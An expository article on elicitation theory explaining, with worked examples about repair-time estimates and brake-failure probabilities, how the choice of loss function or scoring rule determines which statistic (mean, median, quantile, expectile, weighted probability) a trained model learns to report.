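# Which statistic a model learns to report when training penalises errors unequally

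## What does a training penalty have to do with what a model reports?

A forecaster who must give a single number for an uncertain outcome could reasonably give the average of the possibilities, the middle value, the most likely value, or a figure on the safe side. Elicitation theory studies how the penalty for a wrong answer determines that choice. Much of it concerns people who are paid for their forecasts, but it also applies to machine learning because training adjusts a model to lower a penalty. In *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, Frongillo and Waggoner treat the rules for paying forecasters and the loss functions of machine learning as the same mathematical object.

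### One repair and four possible answers

A workshop asks a model how many hours a repair will take. Suppose the fault description supports a 40% chance of 2 hours, a 20% chance of 3 hours, a 20% chance of 4 hours, and a 20% chance of 10 hours because a part may be missing. This probability distribution is the model's *belief*, and the number it gives the workshop is its *report*. After the repair, the *penalty* (or loss) measures how bad the report was, given the actual time. A reward is a penalty with the sign reversed.

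The outcome is unknown when the model answers, so what matters is the *expected penalty*, which is the sum of the penalties for each possible outcome, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. If the penalty is the size of the error in hours, a report of 3 hours has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.0.

A *statistic* is a rule that turns a distribution into a number. The *mean*, the average weighted by probability, is 4.2 hours here. The *mode*, or most likely value, is 2 hours. A *quantile* is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. For a discrete distribution like this one, it is the first value at which the cumulative probability reaches that share. The *median* is the 0.5-quantile, here 3 hours, and the 0.9-quantile is 10 hours. The table gives the expected penalty for reporting each of these four values under four different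 penalty rules.

| Report | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error, with underestimates costing nine times as much | 1 for any miss, 0 for an exact hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (mode) | 13.8 | 2.2 | 19.8 | **0.6** |
| 3 hours (median) | 10.4 | **2.0** | 14.8 | 0.8 |
| 4.2 hours (mean) | **8.96** | 2.32 | 11.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 hours (0.9-quantile) | 42.6 | 5.8 | **5.8** | 0.8 |

The model's belief is the same under every penalty, but the best report differs for each. The bold figures are the lowest for any possible report, not only the four shown. Under the lopsided penalty in the third column, known as pinball loss, the best report is 10 hours for a job that will most likely take 2. A customer who hears "10 hours" cannot tell from the number alone whether the model has strong evidence that the job will be long or gave a high estimate because the penalty punishes underestimates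 more heavily.

The belief in this account is a modelling assumption, and nobody reads the four percentages from inside a neural network. Economists make the same assumption about people. *Dual Scoring* notes that a person's behaviour may be consistent with a probabilistic assessment even if she does not perceive that she holds one.

### Stated probabilities and calibration

Models also report probabilities. If the workshop asks whether the repair will finish within four hours, the answer is 0.8 under the belief above. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the repair finishes in time and 0 if it does not. Its expected value is 0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q² = 0.16 + (q − 0.8)². The expected score is therefore lowest, at 0.16, when the model reports 0.8. It rises to 0.17 for a report of 0.9 and 0.20 for a claim of certainty.

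A penalty on stated probabilities is a *proper scoring rule* if stating one's true belief minimises its expected value, and it is *strictly proper* if nothing else does. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit the Brier score to Brier (1950) and another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, to Good (1952). The logarithmic score depends only on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

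Replacing the squared difference with the absolute difference is enough to make the penalty improper. For a forecaster whose belief is 0.8, the expected penalty becomes 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q. This is lowest at q = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. This happens because the median minimises expected absolute error, and the median of a 0-or-1 outcome is 1 whenever the event is more likely than not. Expected squared error is instead minimised by the mean, which for such an outcome is its probability.

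Some rewards for language models still have this problem. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) discusses two recent rewards for stated confidence. One is the negative of the absolute difference between a smoothed measure of accuracy and the model's confidence. The other is meant to separate true answers from hallucinations. Neither is proper, so neither necessarily pushes the model towards calibrated confidence.

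A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. If a model gives each of fifty repairs a 0.8 chance of finishing in time, it is calibrated at that level if forty do and overconfident if only thirty do. A single repair is not enough to tell. Gneiting and Raftery describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events, whereas *sharpness*, which is how concentrated the forecasts are, depends only on the forecasts.

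Calibration also doesn't show that a model can distinguish one case from another. Suppose 60% of repairs finish within four hours. A model that answers 0.6 every time is calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.24, but it gives easy and hard jobs the same probability. A model that correctly gives 0.9 to half the jobs and 0.3 to the other half is also calibrated, and has a better average score of 0.15.

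### The definition of "elicit"

A model gives a report r about an unknown outcome Y and receives the penalty L(r, y) if the outcome is y. Frongillo and Kash (2015) define elicitation in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*. A penalty L *elicits* a statistic over a class of beliefs if, for every belief in the class, the value of the statistic is the only report that minimises the expected penalty E[L(r, Y)]. A statistic is *elicitable* if at least one penalty elicits it.

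Without the words "no other report", every statistic would meet the definition. Brehmer (2017) points out in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* that a constant penalty is consistent with every statistic, since all reports do equally well under it. Whether a penalty elicits a statistic also depends on the class of beliefs considered. If a belief is split evenly between 2 and 10 hours, every report from 2 to 10 has an expected absolute error of 4, so absolute error elicits the median only over beliefs that have a single median. For squared error, the class must exclude distributions whose tails are so heavy that the expected penalty is infinite.

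For the mean, the proof takes a few lines. Let m be the mean of the belief. Then

(r − Y)² = (r − m)² + 2(r − m)(m − Y) + (m − Y)².

In expectation, the middle term is zero because the expected value of Y is m. The last term becomes the variance of the belief, which does not depend on the report. Only (r − m)² depends on the report, and it is zero at r = m and positive everywhere else. In the repair example, the expected squared error is 8.96 + (r − 4.2)², which reproduces the first column of the table.

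Multiplying the whole penalty by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, does not change the best report. The best report depends on how the penalties for different errors compare with one another. Some statistics cannot be elicited by any penalty, and the variance is the standard example.

### How the theory developed

Work on proper scoring rules came first. According to *Eliciting Private Information from Selfish Agents*, a dissertation on the subject, John McCarthy observed in 1956 that such rules derive from convex functions, and Leonard Savage showed explicitly in 1971 how to build a rule from one. Savage also identified the penalties that elicit the mean. Under mild conditions they all have the form

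L(r, y) = φ(y) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(y − r),

where φ is a convex function. Setting φ(r) = r² gives squared error. Other choices give other penalties, and some of these charge more for an underestimate than for an equally large overestimate while still eliciting the mean. An unequal penalty therefore usually moves the best report away from the mean, but it does not have to.

In 1985 Kent Osband extended the theory from the mean to statistics in general. He never published the work, but it was influential. He showed that if two beliefs give the same value of an elicitable statistic, any mixture of the two must also give that value. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham coined the word "elicitable" in 2008 and introduced a measure of how many numbers a forecaster has to report when one is not enough. In 2011 Tilmann Gneiting reviewed the consequences for everyday forecasting. His review drew the attention of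 researchers in finance, who began checking which measures of risk are elicitable.

*Elicitability* (2025) treats beliefs about a hidden quantity when a penalty can depend only on the result of an experiment. Such a penalty cannot distinguish between two beliefs that predict the same distribution of results. In the workshop, if a worn bearing and a bent shaft take equally long to fix, no penalty on the estimated hours can reveal which fault is more likely given the model's information.

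### Announced penalties, training penalties and unscored reports

The definition doesn't specify how the penalty influences the report. The simplest way to influence a human forecaster is to announce the penalty. Frongillo and Kash describe a penalty as an incentive for a selfish, risk-neutral agent, one who cares only about the expected penalty. Such a forecaster can work out the best report and state it.

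*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009), the preprint of the 2011 review, uses a simulation to show that the choice of error measure can change which forecaster scores best. Three forecasters predicted a volatile asset value 100,000 times. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and always reported the true mean. The "optimist" always said 5 and the "pessimist" always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error, the pessimist averaged 0.96 and the statistician 0.97. When Gneiting divided each absolute error by the forecast, the optimist had the lowest average.

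The statistician scored poorly because she reported the mean under penalties that favoured other statistics, not because her knowledge was faulty. A forecaster with the same knowledge who also knew the penalty would have reported 0.455 times the mean under absolute error and 2.366 times the mean under the relative measure, and would have beaten all three forecasters under both. Gneiting recommends either disclosing the penalty beforehand or naming the desired statistic and scoring it with a penalty that suits it.

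Training works differently, because the model does not need to be given the penalty. Suppose the training data contain a thousand repairs with identical fault descriptions: 400 took 2 hours, 200 took 3, 200 took 4 and 200 took 10. The network receives the same input each time, so it must output one number for all of them. Suppose that number is currently 5, and that each hour of underestimate is again penalised nine times as heavily as an hour of overestimate. The output is too high for 800 of the jobs, and each of these pulls it down with a strength of 1. It is too low for the other 200, and each of these pulls it up with a strength of 9. The total upward pull is 1,800 and the total downward pull is 800, so training raises the output until it settles at 10.

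When researchers say that such a model "reports the 0.9-quantile", they mean that training pushes its output towards that quantile. The network doesn't have to intend to be cautious or represent the penalty anywhere. Frongillo and Waggoner describe the ordinary cases in the same way, saying that training on squared error fits the mean of the outcomes for each input and training on absolute error fits the median, as long as the model is flexible enough to express the solution.

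With language models, the reward may depend on only part of what the model writes. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this encourages guessing. An answer with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.3, while "I don't know" gets 0. If the model also states its confidence, that number has no effect on the reward.

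*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) closes this gap by also scoring the stated confidence with a proper scoring rule. It proves that, for a particular class of such rules, the combined reward favours both the most likely answer and calibrated confidence.

Many reports carry no penalty. For example, a customer who asks a chatbot for a repair estimate will usually never score the reply. The economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, quoted by Gneiting, point out that surveys often ask human forecasters for their "best prediction" without defining "best", so some may give means, others medians or modes, and others various quantiles. A trained model may answer an unscored question using habits it learned from rewards on other tasks. Researchers can't predict from elicitation theory which habits will carry over, so they have to find out by experiment.

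### What the theory assumes about training

To get from "this penalty elicits that statistic" to a prediction about a trained model, one needs three assumptions.

The first is that training reaches the optimum. A network may be too small to represent the best answer, training may stop early, or there may be too little data. About 7% of the time, a sample of twenty repairs from the distribution above contains at most one ten-hour job. The total penalty under the nine-to-one rule is then lowest at 4 hours or below, so a model that fits the sample perfectly will still miss the 0.9-quantile of the true distribution.

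The theory also assumes that training uses the reward as written. In practice, graders make mistakes, and training algorithms often rescale rewards before using them. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant is harmless, for the reason given above, but multiplying by a factor that changes between batches of answers might not be.

Finally, the report must not affect the outcome. If the mechanic paces the work to fill the estimate, a report of 10 hours makes a ten-hour repair more likely, so the report no longer has a fixed distribution to summarise. There is also a problem when the report guides a choice. If the workshop asks for estimates for two mechanics and hires the one with the lower figure, it never learns how long the other would have taken, so it can score only one of the two estimates. Chen and Kash study forecasts of this kind, where the information depends on which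 decision someone makes, in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*.

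## Which statistic of a numerical quantity does a lopsided penalty select?

If training reaches the optimum, uses the penalty as written and produces reports that don't affect the outcome, one can find the best report r by writing the expected penalty as a function of r and finding where its slope is zero. Penalties that weight one kind of error more heavily come up in many fields, but Christoffersen and Diebold (2000), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, describe the theory for them as "not well developed" before solving two leading cases analytically.

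The calculations are simpler with a continuous belief than with the four-outcome repair. Suppose a mechanic is looking for an intermittent fault. The chance of finding it in the next hour is the same however long the search has already lasted, and the average search takes 10 hours. The belief about the length of the search, Y, is an exponential distribution with mean 10, and the probability that the search lasts longer than r hours is exp(−r/10). About 63% of searches end before the mean, and a few are very long.

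### A fixed cost per hour selects a quantile

Let each hour of underestimate cost a and each hour of overestimate cost b. This is the pinball loss:

L(r, y) = a(y − r) if y > r, and b(r − y) if y ≤ r.

Now raise the report by a small amount d. If the outcome lies above the report, the penalty falls by a·d. If it lies below, the penalty rises by b·d. Write F(r) for the probability that the outcome is at most r. The slope of the expected penalty is then

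bF(r) − a(1 − F(r)).

The slope is zero when F(r) = a/(a + b). Since F never decreases, the slope goes from negative to positive as r grows, so this point is a minimum. The best report is therefore the quantile at level a/(a + b), which is the median when the penalties a and b are equal.

For the fault search, F(r) = 1 − exp(−r/10), so the quantile at level q is −10 log(1 − q), where log is the natural logarithm. The median is 6.9 hours. If underestimates are penalised twice as heavily as overestimates, the best report is the 2/3-quantile, 11.0 hours. If they are penalised nine times as heavily, it is the 0.9-quantile, 23.0 hours. If overestimates are instead penalised nine times as heavily as underestimates, it is the 0.1-quantile, 1.1 hours.

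Under the nine-to-one penalty, a model that reports the mean of 10 hours has an expected penalty of 36.8, compared with 23.0 at the best report. But the expected penalty changes little near its minimum. Reports of 20 and 26 hours both have expected penalties within about 2% of the minimum, so a model can be several hours away from the 0.9-quantile and still have a training loss close to the lowest possible.

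The slope depends on the probability of an underestimate but not on its size. Adding an hour to the reported estimate reduces the penalty by the same amount whether the search would have overrun by two hours or two hundred. If the 10% of searches that last longer than 23.0 hours each ran ten times as far past that point, the mean of the belief would rise from 10 to 19 hours, but the 0.9-quantile would stay at 23.0. Koenker (2016), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, calls quantiles "inherently local" because probability can move around on either side of the median without changing it, provided none of it crosses over. This makes a quantile robust to a few extreme values in the training data, but it also means that a 0.9-quantile does not measure how bad the worst tenth of outcomes would be.

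Koenker traces the use of unequal linear penalties at least as far back as Edgeworth in 1888. In *Regression Quantiles* (1978), Bassett and Koenker extended the idea from a single list of numbers to linear models, in which the estimate depends on other variables. The ratio of the two penalties still determines roughly what share of the data falls below the estimates. Suppose a linear model with five coefficients, including a constant term, is fitted to 1,000 searches with the nine-to-one penalty. Barring coincidences in the data, between 895 and 900 of the searches will be shorter than the model's estimates. If the true relationship is not linear, the share can still be too high for some kinds of fault and too low for others, even though it is right for the data as a whole.

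Quantiles also come up in betting. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, consider a bettor who loses a stake if the outcome is at or below a threshold and wins a fixed amount if it is above. With a stake of 1 and a net gain of 9, the bettor should accept exactly when the 0.9-quantile of their belief is above the threshold. Someone with the exponential belief should bet that the search will last more than 20 hours, even though they give this only a 14% chance, and should decline the same bet with a threshold of 25 hours.

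### Weighted squared error selects an expectile

Squaring the errors makes the size of a miss matter. Give squared underestimates the weight a and squared overestimates the weight b. Raising the report slightly now saves more when the underestimate is large, because the slope of a squared error is proportional to the error. The expected penalty is lowest when

a·E[(Y − r)⁺] = b·E[(r − Y)⁺],

where (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The first expectation is the average underestimate, counting an overestimate as zero, and the second is the average overestimate, counted in the same way. The solution is the *expectile* at level a/(a + b). With equal weights the equation reduces to r = E[Y], so the mean is the 0.5-expectile.

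For the fault search, the average underestimate is 10 exp(−r/10). The average overestimate is larger than this by r − 10, since the difference between the two is just the average of r − Y. With weights of nine to one, the condition becomes

80 exp(−r/10) = r − 10,

which has the solution r ≈ 20.4 hours. At that report the average underestimate is 1.3 hours and the average overestimate is 11.7, nine times as much.

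The chance that a 0.9-expectile is high enough depends on the shape of the belief. It is 87% for the exponential belief, 81% for a normal belief, and 75% for a belief spread evenly over an interval. A reader who mistakes the expectile for a 0.9-quantile, which has a 90% chance of being high enough, will therefore overrate its safety in all three cases.

Expectiles respond to the far tail: when the longest tenth of searches overrun ten times as far, the 0.9-expectile rises from 20.4 to 69.3 hours. The quantile is the right number for a workshop that pays the same fee for every hour of delay, because its cost is linear. If long delays do disproportionate damage, a penalty that grows faster than the error describes the workshop's costs better.

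Newey and Powell (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, introduced expectiles, a counterpart to regression quantiles that is much simpler to calculate. They also used expectiles to test whether a regression's errors are symmetric and have constant spread.

Expectiles long lacked an intuitive interpretation, and Ehm and colleagues supply one from investment. An investor pays a fixed price for an uncertain revenue, keeps half of any profit after a 50% tax, and bears all of any loss because losses are not deductible. The highest price worth paying is the 1/3-expectile of the investor's probability distribution for the revenue. If that distribution is exponential with mean 10, the price is 7.7. With no tax, or with losses fully deductible, the highest price would be the mean.

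### An exponential penalty and its breaking point

The pinball loss and the weighted squared error both keep a fixed ratio between the two kinds of error. A miss in the expensive direction costs nine times as much as an equal miss in the other, whatever its size. The LINEX penalty (short for linear-exponential) has a ratio that grows with the miss. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, credits it to a 1975 paper by Hal Varian on real estate assessment. With a positive constant k, the version that punishes underestimates more heavily is

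L(r, y) = exp(k(y − r)) − k(y − r) − 1.

The exponential term dominates for large underestimates, and the linear term for large overestimates. At k = 0.05, an underestimate of 10 hours is penalised 1.4 times as heavily as an overestimate of 10 hours, and for misses of 100 hours the ratio is 36. When k(y − r) is small, the penalty is close to k²(y − r)²/2, an ordinary squared error, so the penalty is noticeably lopsided only for larger misses.

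Setting the slope of the expected penalty to zero gives E[exp(k(Y − r))] = 1. The factor exp(−kr) does not depend on the outcome and comes out of the expectation, which leaves

r = (1/k) log E[exp(kY)].

For the exponential belief, E[exp(kY)] equals 1/(1 − 10k) when k is below 0.1. The best report is 10.5 hours at k = 0.01, 13.9 at k = 0.05 and 25.6 at k = 0.09. When k is 0.1 or more, E[exp(kY)] is infinite, and so is the expected penalty for every finite report. This is because the probability of a search of length y falls in proportion to exp(−y/10), while the penalty for missing it grows at least as fast, like exp(ky).

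A model trained on a finite sample would still give a finite answer. But at k = 0.2, each tenfold increase in data would add about 11.5 hours to the typical report, without limit, because the report depends mainly on the longest search in the sample.

The value of k at which the LINEX report becomes infinite depends on the far tail of the belief, which is hard to learn from data. Stretching the longest tenth of searches as before leaves the 0.9-quantile unchanged and roughly triples the 0.9-expectile, but makes the LINEX report infinite at k = 0.05. An exponential penalty therefore makes the report depend on the model's assumptions about events rarer than any in its training set, unless the possible outcomes have an upper limit.

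If the belief about Y is normal, E[exp(kY)] is finite for every k, because the tails fall off faster than any exponential. With mean m and variance v, E[exp(kY)] = exp(km + k²v/2), and the best report is m + kv/2. Zellner defines the error as forecast minus outcome, so the shift kv/2 has the opposite sign in his formula.

### Many penalties select the same statistic

A statistic does not determine its penalty. Squared error has the slope 2(r − y) at each outcome y, and the average of this slope is zero only when r equals the mean m. Multiply the slope by any positive function h(r) of the report. The average becomes 2h(r)(r − m), which is still zero only at the mean. Adding up the new slopes over r gives a different penalty that elicits the same statistic. This construction is known as Osband's principle. For the mean it leads to Savage's class, the penalties built from a convex function φ,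 with the second derivative of φ in the role of h. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a user guide to these penalties, gives the corresponding factor for quantiles. There, the penalties take the form

L(r, y) = (1{r ≥ y} − τ)(g(r) − g(y)),

where τ is the level of the quantile, 1{r ≥ y} is 1 if the report is at least the outcome and 0 otherwise, and g is any increasing function, whose derivative plays the role of h. Setting g(r) = r gives the pinball loss, up to a constant factor. For expectiles, Gneiting proved that the penalties are those of Savage's class with one weight for underestimates and another for overestimates. Under mild smoothness conditions, no other penalties elicit these statistics.

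For quantiles, g can be any increasing function because such a function keeps outcomes in the same order, so the share of probability below the report stays the same. A workshop could measure errors in the logarithm of the hours, which would make a forecast of 2 hours for a 4-hour search as bad as a forecast of 20 hours for a 40-hour search. With nine-to-one costs, the best report would still be 23.0 hours.

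Ehm and colleagues use bets to explain why different penalties can select the same quantile. They show that every penalty for the 0.9-quantile is a weighted combination of simple penalties, one for each threshold, and that each simple penalty corresponds to a nine-to-one bet on whether the outcome will exceed its threshold. The pinball loss weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic version gives more weight to low ones. A forecaster who knows the 0.9-quantile can make the best choice in every bet, so the 0.9-quantile is the best report whatever the weights.

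One of the unequal-looking penalties in Savage's class is QLIKE, which applies to positive quantities and is common in forecasts of financial volatility:

L(r, y) = y/r − log(y/r) − 1.

*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) obtains this penalty by setting φ(r) = −log r. If a search takes 10 hours, the penalty is 0.31 for a report of 5 hours and 0.07 for a report of 15, so underestimating by 5 hours is penalised more than four times as heavily as overestimating by 5. But the expected penalty depends on the report only through m/r + log r, where m is the mean. This is lowest at r = m, so the best report for the fault search is the mean, 10 hours.

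The apparent lopsidedness depends on whether the report or the outcome is varied. If the report stays at 10 hours and the outcome varies instead, the penalty is 0.09 for an outcome of 15, an underestimate of 5 hours, and 0.19 for an outcome of 5, so the overestimate is penalised more. The two comparisons agree for a penalty that depends only on the difference between report and outcome, as the pinball loss and LINEX do. For other penalties, they can disagree about which error is penalised more.

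An asymmetric penalty is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to move the best report away from the mean. For each of seven penalty functions, the table lists the penalty for missing a 10-hour outcome by 5 hours in each direction and the best report under the exponential belief.

| Penalty | Cost of reporting 5 | Cost of reporting 15 | Best report (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 25 | 25 | 10 |
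| QLIKE | 0.31 | 0.07 | 10 |
| Absolute error | 5 | 5 | 6.9 |
| Absolute error between logarithms | 0.69 | 0.41 | 6.9 |
| Squared error between logarithms | 0.48 | 0.16 | 5.6 |
| Squared error multiplied by the outcome | 250 | 250 | 20 |
| Absolute error divided by the outcome | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Squared error between logarithms penalises the underestimate almost three times as heavily, yet the report that minimises it is well below the mean. At the minimum, log r equals the average of log Y, so r is the geometric mean. Very long searches affect the geometric mean less than they affect the ordinary mean. Modellers often apply such transformations to skewed quantities, and Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025), in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*, work out the general case. When the loss is the squared error between g(r) and g(y), the best report is the value whose transform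 equals the average of the transformed outcomes. LINEX selects a statistic of the same kind, with g(y) = exp(ky).

The last two rows of the table come from weights that depend on the outcome. Gneiting shows that when a penalty is multiplied by a weight w(y), the best report is the original statistic of a changed belief, in which each outcome's probability is multiplied by w(y) and then rescaled. Weighting each search by its length doubles the report from 10 to 20 hours. Over-representing long searches in the training data would have the same effect, even with a symmetric penalty.

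Dividing by the outcome has the opposite effect. Under the exponential belief, outcomes can be arbitrarily close to zero, so any positive report has an infinite expected percentage error. A report of zero is always off by exactly 100%, which makes it the best report. This is an extreme case, but Gneiting warns that absolute percentage error generally tends to favour severe underestimates. He cites three surveys of business forecasters, published between 1995 and 2007, in which between 44% and 52% of respondents used this measure.

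Multiplying a whole penalty by a positive function of the report can change which statistic it elicits, unlike multiplying its slope, as Osband's principle does. Patton's *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (2014) describes a penalty with linear and exponential terms that resembles LINEX but elicits the mean. Apart from a constant factor, it is LINEX multiplied by exp(kr). At k = 0.05, multiplying by exp(kr) lowers the best report for the fault search from 13.9 hours to 10. The extra penalty on high reports exactly offsets the incentive to guard against long searches, whatever the shape of the belief, provided the expected penalty is finite.

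### Why the choice within a class can still matter

Two penalties that elicit the same statistic have the same best report, but they can rank two imperfect reports differently. Patton proves that all penalties in Savage's class rank two forecasters in the same order if both use correct models without estimation error and one has all the information the other has. If any of these conditions fails, the order can depend on the penalty. He compared two surveys of expected US inflation, one of professional forecasters and one of consumers. The professionals did better under squared error, but the consumers did better under members of the class that penalise errors in one direction more heavily.

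The same thing happens when a model is too simple to express the right answer. Suppose two kinds of fault are equally common, one in machines of size 1 and the other in machines of size 2, and both take an average of 10 hours to find. The model can only multiply machine size by a constant. Squared error is lowest when the constant is 6, so the model reports 6 and 12 hours. QLIKE is lowest when the constant is 7.5, so the model reports 7.5 and 15 hours. A more flexible model would report 10 hours for both kinds under either penalty. Knowing that a penalty elicits the mean is therefore not enough to predict what a model this limited will report.

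There is also evidence that penalties outside the class can work poorly for quantiles. Lopez in 1999 and Caporin in 2008 proposed penalties for judging estimates of value-at-risk, the finance industry's name for a quantile of losses. Caporin reported in the same work that these penalties often failed to distinguish the true process from rival models. Gneiting points out that these penalties do not have the form that a quantile requires.

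### The shift depends on the uncertainty

If a model is certain of the outcome, the mean and every quantile, expectile and LINEX report are the same number. If it is uncertain but its belief is symmetric, the mean and median still agree. Gneiting cites a theorem by Clive Granger that extends this to other penalties. If the belief has a continuous, symmetric density with a single peak, its centre is a best report under any penalty that is a symmetric function of the error and lowest at zero. Squared error and absolute error are two such penalties.

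A lopsided penalty shifts the report away from the centre of the belief even when the belief is symmetric, and the size of the shift depends on the spread. For a normal belief with standard deviation s, the nine-to-one pinball loss adds 1.28s to the mean, and the nine-to-one squared error adds 0.86s. LINEX adds ks²/2, so doubling s quadruples the shift.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Shift under pinball loss, nine to one | Shift under squared error, nine to one | Shift under LINEX, k = 0.05 |
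|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 5 hours | 6.4 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| 20 hours | 25.6 | 17.2 | 10.0 |

The same penalty therefore shifts different reports by different amounts, which can change their order. Suppose one overhaul is expected to take 100 hours, with a standard deviation of 5, and another is expected to take 95 hours, with a standard deviation of 20. Under the nine-to-one pinball loss, a model reports 106 hours for the first and 121 for the second. A manager who uses these reports to choose the job that is shorter on average will choose the wrong one.

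Better information also changes the average report. Over many fault searches, a model given only the overall distribution reports 23.0 hours each time. A model that could predict every search exactly would report the true lengths, which average 10 hours. A newer model may therefore give lower estimates under the same penalty because it has better information, even though the searches are no shorter.

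These shifts complicate the usual check on forecasters, which is whether their errors average to zero. Zellner's main point is that a persistent error in one direction is not evidence of irrationality, since a forecaster who faces unequal penalties should make one. He discusses a study in which almost all forecasters underestimated inflation and most overestimated economic growth. This could have been peculiar to the period, a failure of reasoning, or a rational response to unequal penalties, and he argues that one cannot tell which from past errors alone. If the forecasters are assumed to have used a LINEX penalty and had normally distributed beliefs, one can estimate k by doubling the average of forecast minus outcome and dividing by the average variance.

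That calculation needs many forecasts and a separate estimate of the variance. Even someone who knows the penalty exactly cannot work out the belief from a single report. Under the nine-to-one pinball loss, a report of 23.0 hours could come from an exponential belief with mean 10 hours, a normal belief with mean 16.6 hours and standard deviation 5 hours, or complete certainty that the search will take 23 hours.

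## What does a lopsided penalty do to a stated probability?

Many risk assessments are answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has pneumonia or whether a machine will fail this year. Unlike a belief about hours, the belief behind such an answer is fully described by a single number, because a model that gives an event probability p gives the opposite outcome 1 − p. Someone who knows the penalty may therefore be able to work out the belief from one report, which was impossible for the fault search. Whether they can depends on how the penalty applies to the two errors.

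Suppose the workshop asks how likely a car's brakes are to fail before the next service, and the model's belief is p = 0.05. The workshop considers a missed failure 99 times as bad as a false alarm. It can build this ratio into the training penalty in several ways, which lead to very different reports.

### Weighted absolute error gives only 0 or 1

Let q be the stated probability. If the brakes fail, the report was too low by 1 − q, and each unit of this error costs a. If they hold, it was too high by q, and each unit costs b. The expected penalty is

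ap(1 − q) + b(1 − p)q = ap + q(b − (a + b)p).

The expected penalty is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is at one end. The best report is 1 if p is above b/(a + b) and 0 if p is below it. If p equals b/(a + b), the line is flat and every report does equally well.

With a = 99 and b = 1, the switch comes at 0.01, so the model reports that the brakes will certainly fail. It would report the same for a belief of 0.02 or 0.9, so readers can't recover the belief from the report. This penalty is the pinball loss for an outcome of 0 or 1, and every quantile of such an outcome is also 0 or 1.

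With equal weights, the best report still jumps from 0 to 1, but at a probability of 0.5. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, conclude that absolute error is a penalty for classification, since it identifies the more likely outcome and not its probability. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of an urn holding one red, one green and one blue ball. Whichever ball is drawn, giving each colour probability 1/3 produces a total absolute error of 4/3, while giving each colour probability 0 produces a total of only 1, even though those probabilities make no sense as a set of beliefs.

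Buja and colleagues also check other powers of the error and find that only the square is proper. For a power k greater than 1, setting the slope of the expected penalty to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(k − 1)).

The *odds* of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a belief of 0.8 has odds of 4. If the penalty is the cube of the error, the best report has odds equal to the square root of the belief's odds, which gives 0.67. If the power is 1.5, the odds are squared instead, which gives 0.94. As the power falls towards 1, the best report moves towards 0 or 1. Although these penalties treat overestimates and underestimates alike, most of them make the best report closer to 0.5 or further from it than the belief.

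### Weighting the outcomes multiplies the odds

The workshop could start from a strictly proper score instead, and multiply the penalty by w whenever the brakes fail. For squared error, the expected penalty is

wp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Its slope is zero when wp(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, which gives

q = wp/(wp + 1 − p).

The weight multiplies the odds, giving q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p). For the brakes, p = 0.05 and w = 99, so the best report is 4.95/(4.95 + 0.95) = 0.84.

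The logarithmic score gives the same answer, as does every other strictly proper score. This is because the weighted expected penalty is proportional to the ordinary expected penalty for someone whose belief is wp/(wp + 1 − p), and under a proper score that person's best report is their belief. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Misaligned by Design* for stated probabilities with any number of outcomes. If the probabilities are 0.70 for sound brakes, 0.25 for worn pads and 0.05 for a failing cylinder, a weight of 99 on the cylinder changes the best report to 0.12, 0.04 and 0.84.

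The table compares the two ways of building in the ratio of 99 to 1.

| Belief p | Report under weighted absolute error | Report under weighted squared or logarithmic error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.999 |

The reports in the last column pass 0.5 at a belief of 0.01, the same belief at which weighted absolute error switches the report from 0 to 1. Engineers use such weights because a system that raises the alarm whenever its report exceeds 0.5 then makes the right decision for someone who minds a missed failure 99 times as much as a false alarm. The report is misleading only if read as a probability. Of the cars for which a perfectly trained model reports 0.84, just 5% will have a brake failure.

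Anyone who knows w can undo this distortion by dividing the reported odds by w. The reports also keep the order of the beliefs, whereas with reports in hours, a lopsided penalty can make the shorter of two jobs look longer. But the spacing changes a lot. With a weight of 99, all beliefs between 0.5 and 1 lead to reports between 0.99 and 1, so a model that rounds to whole percentages loses most of the differences among them.

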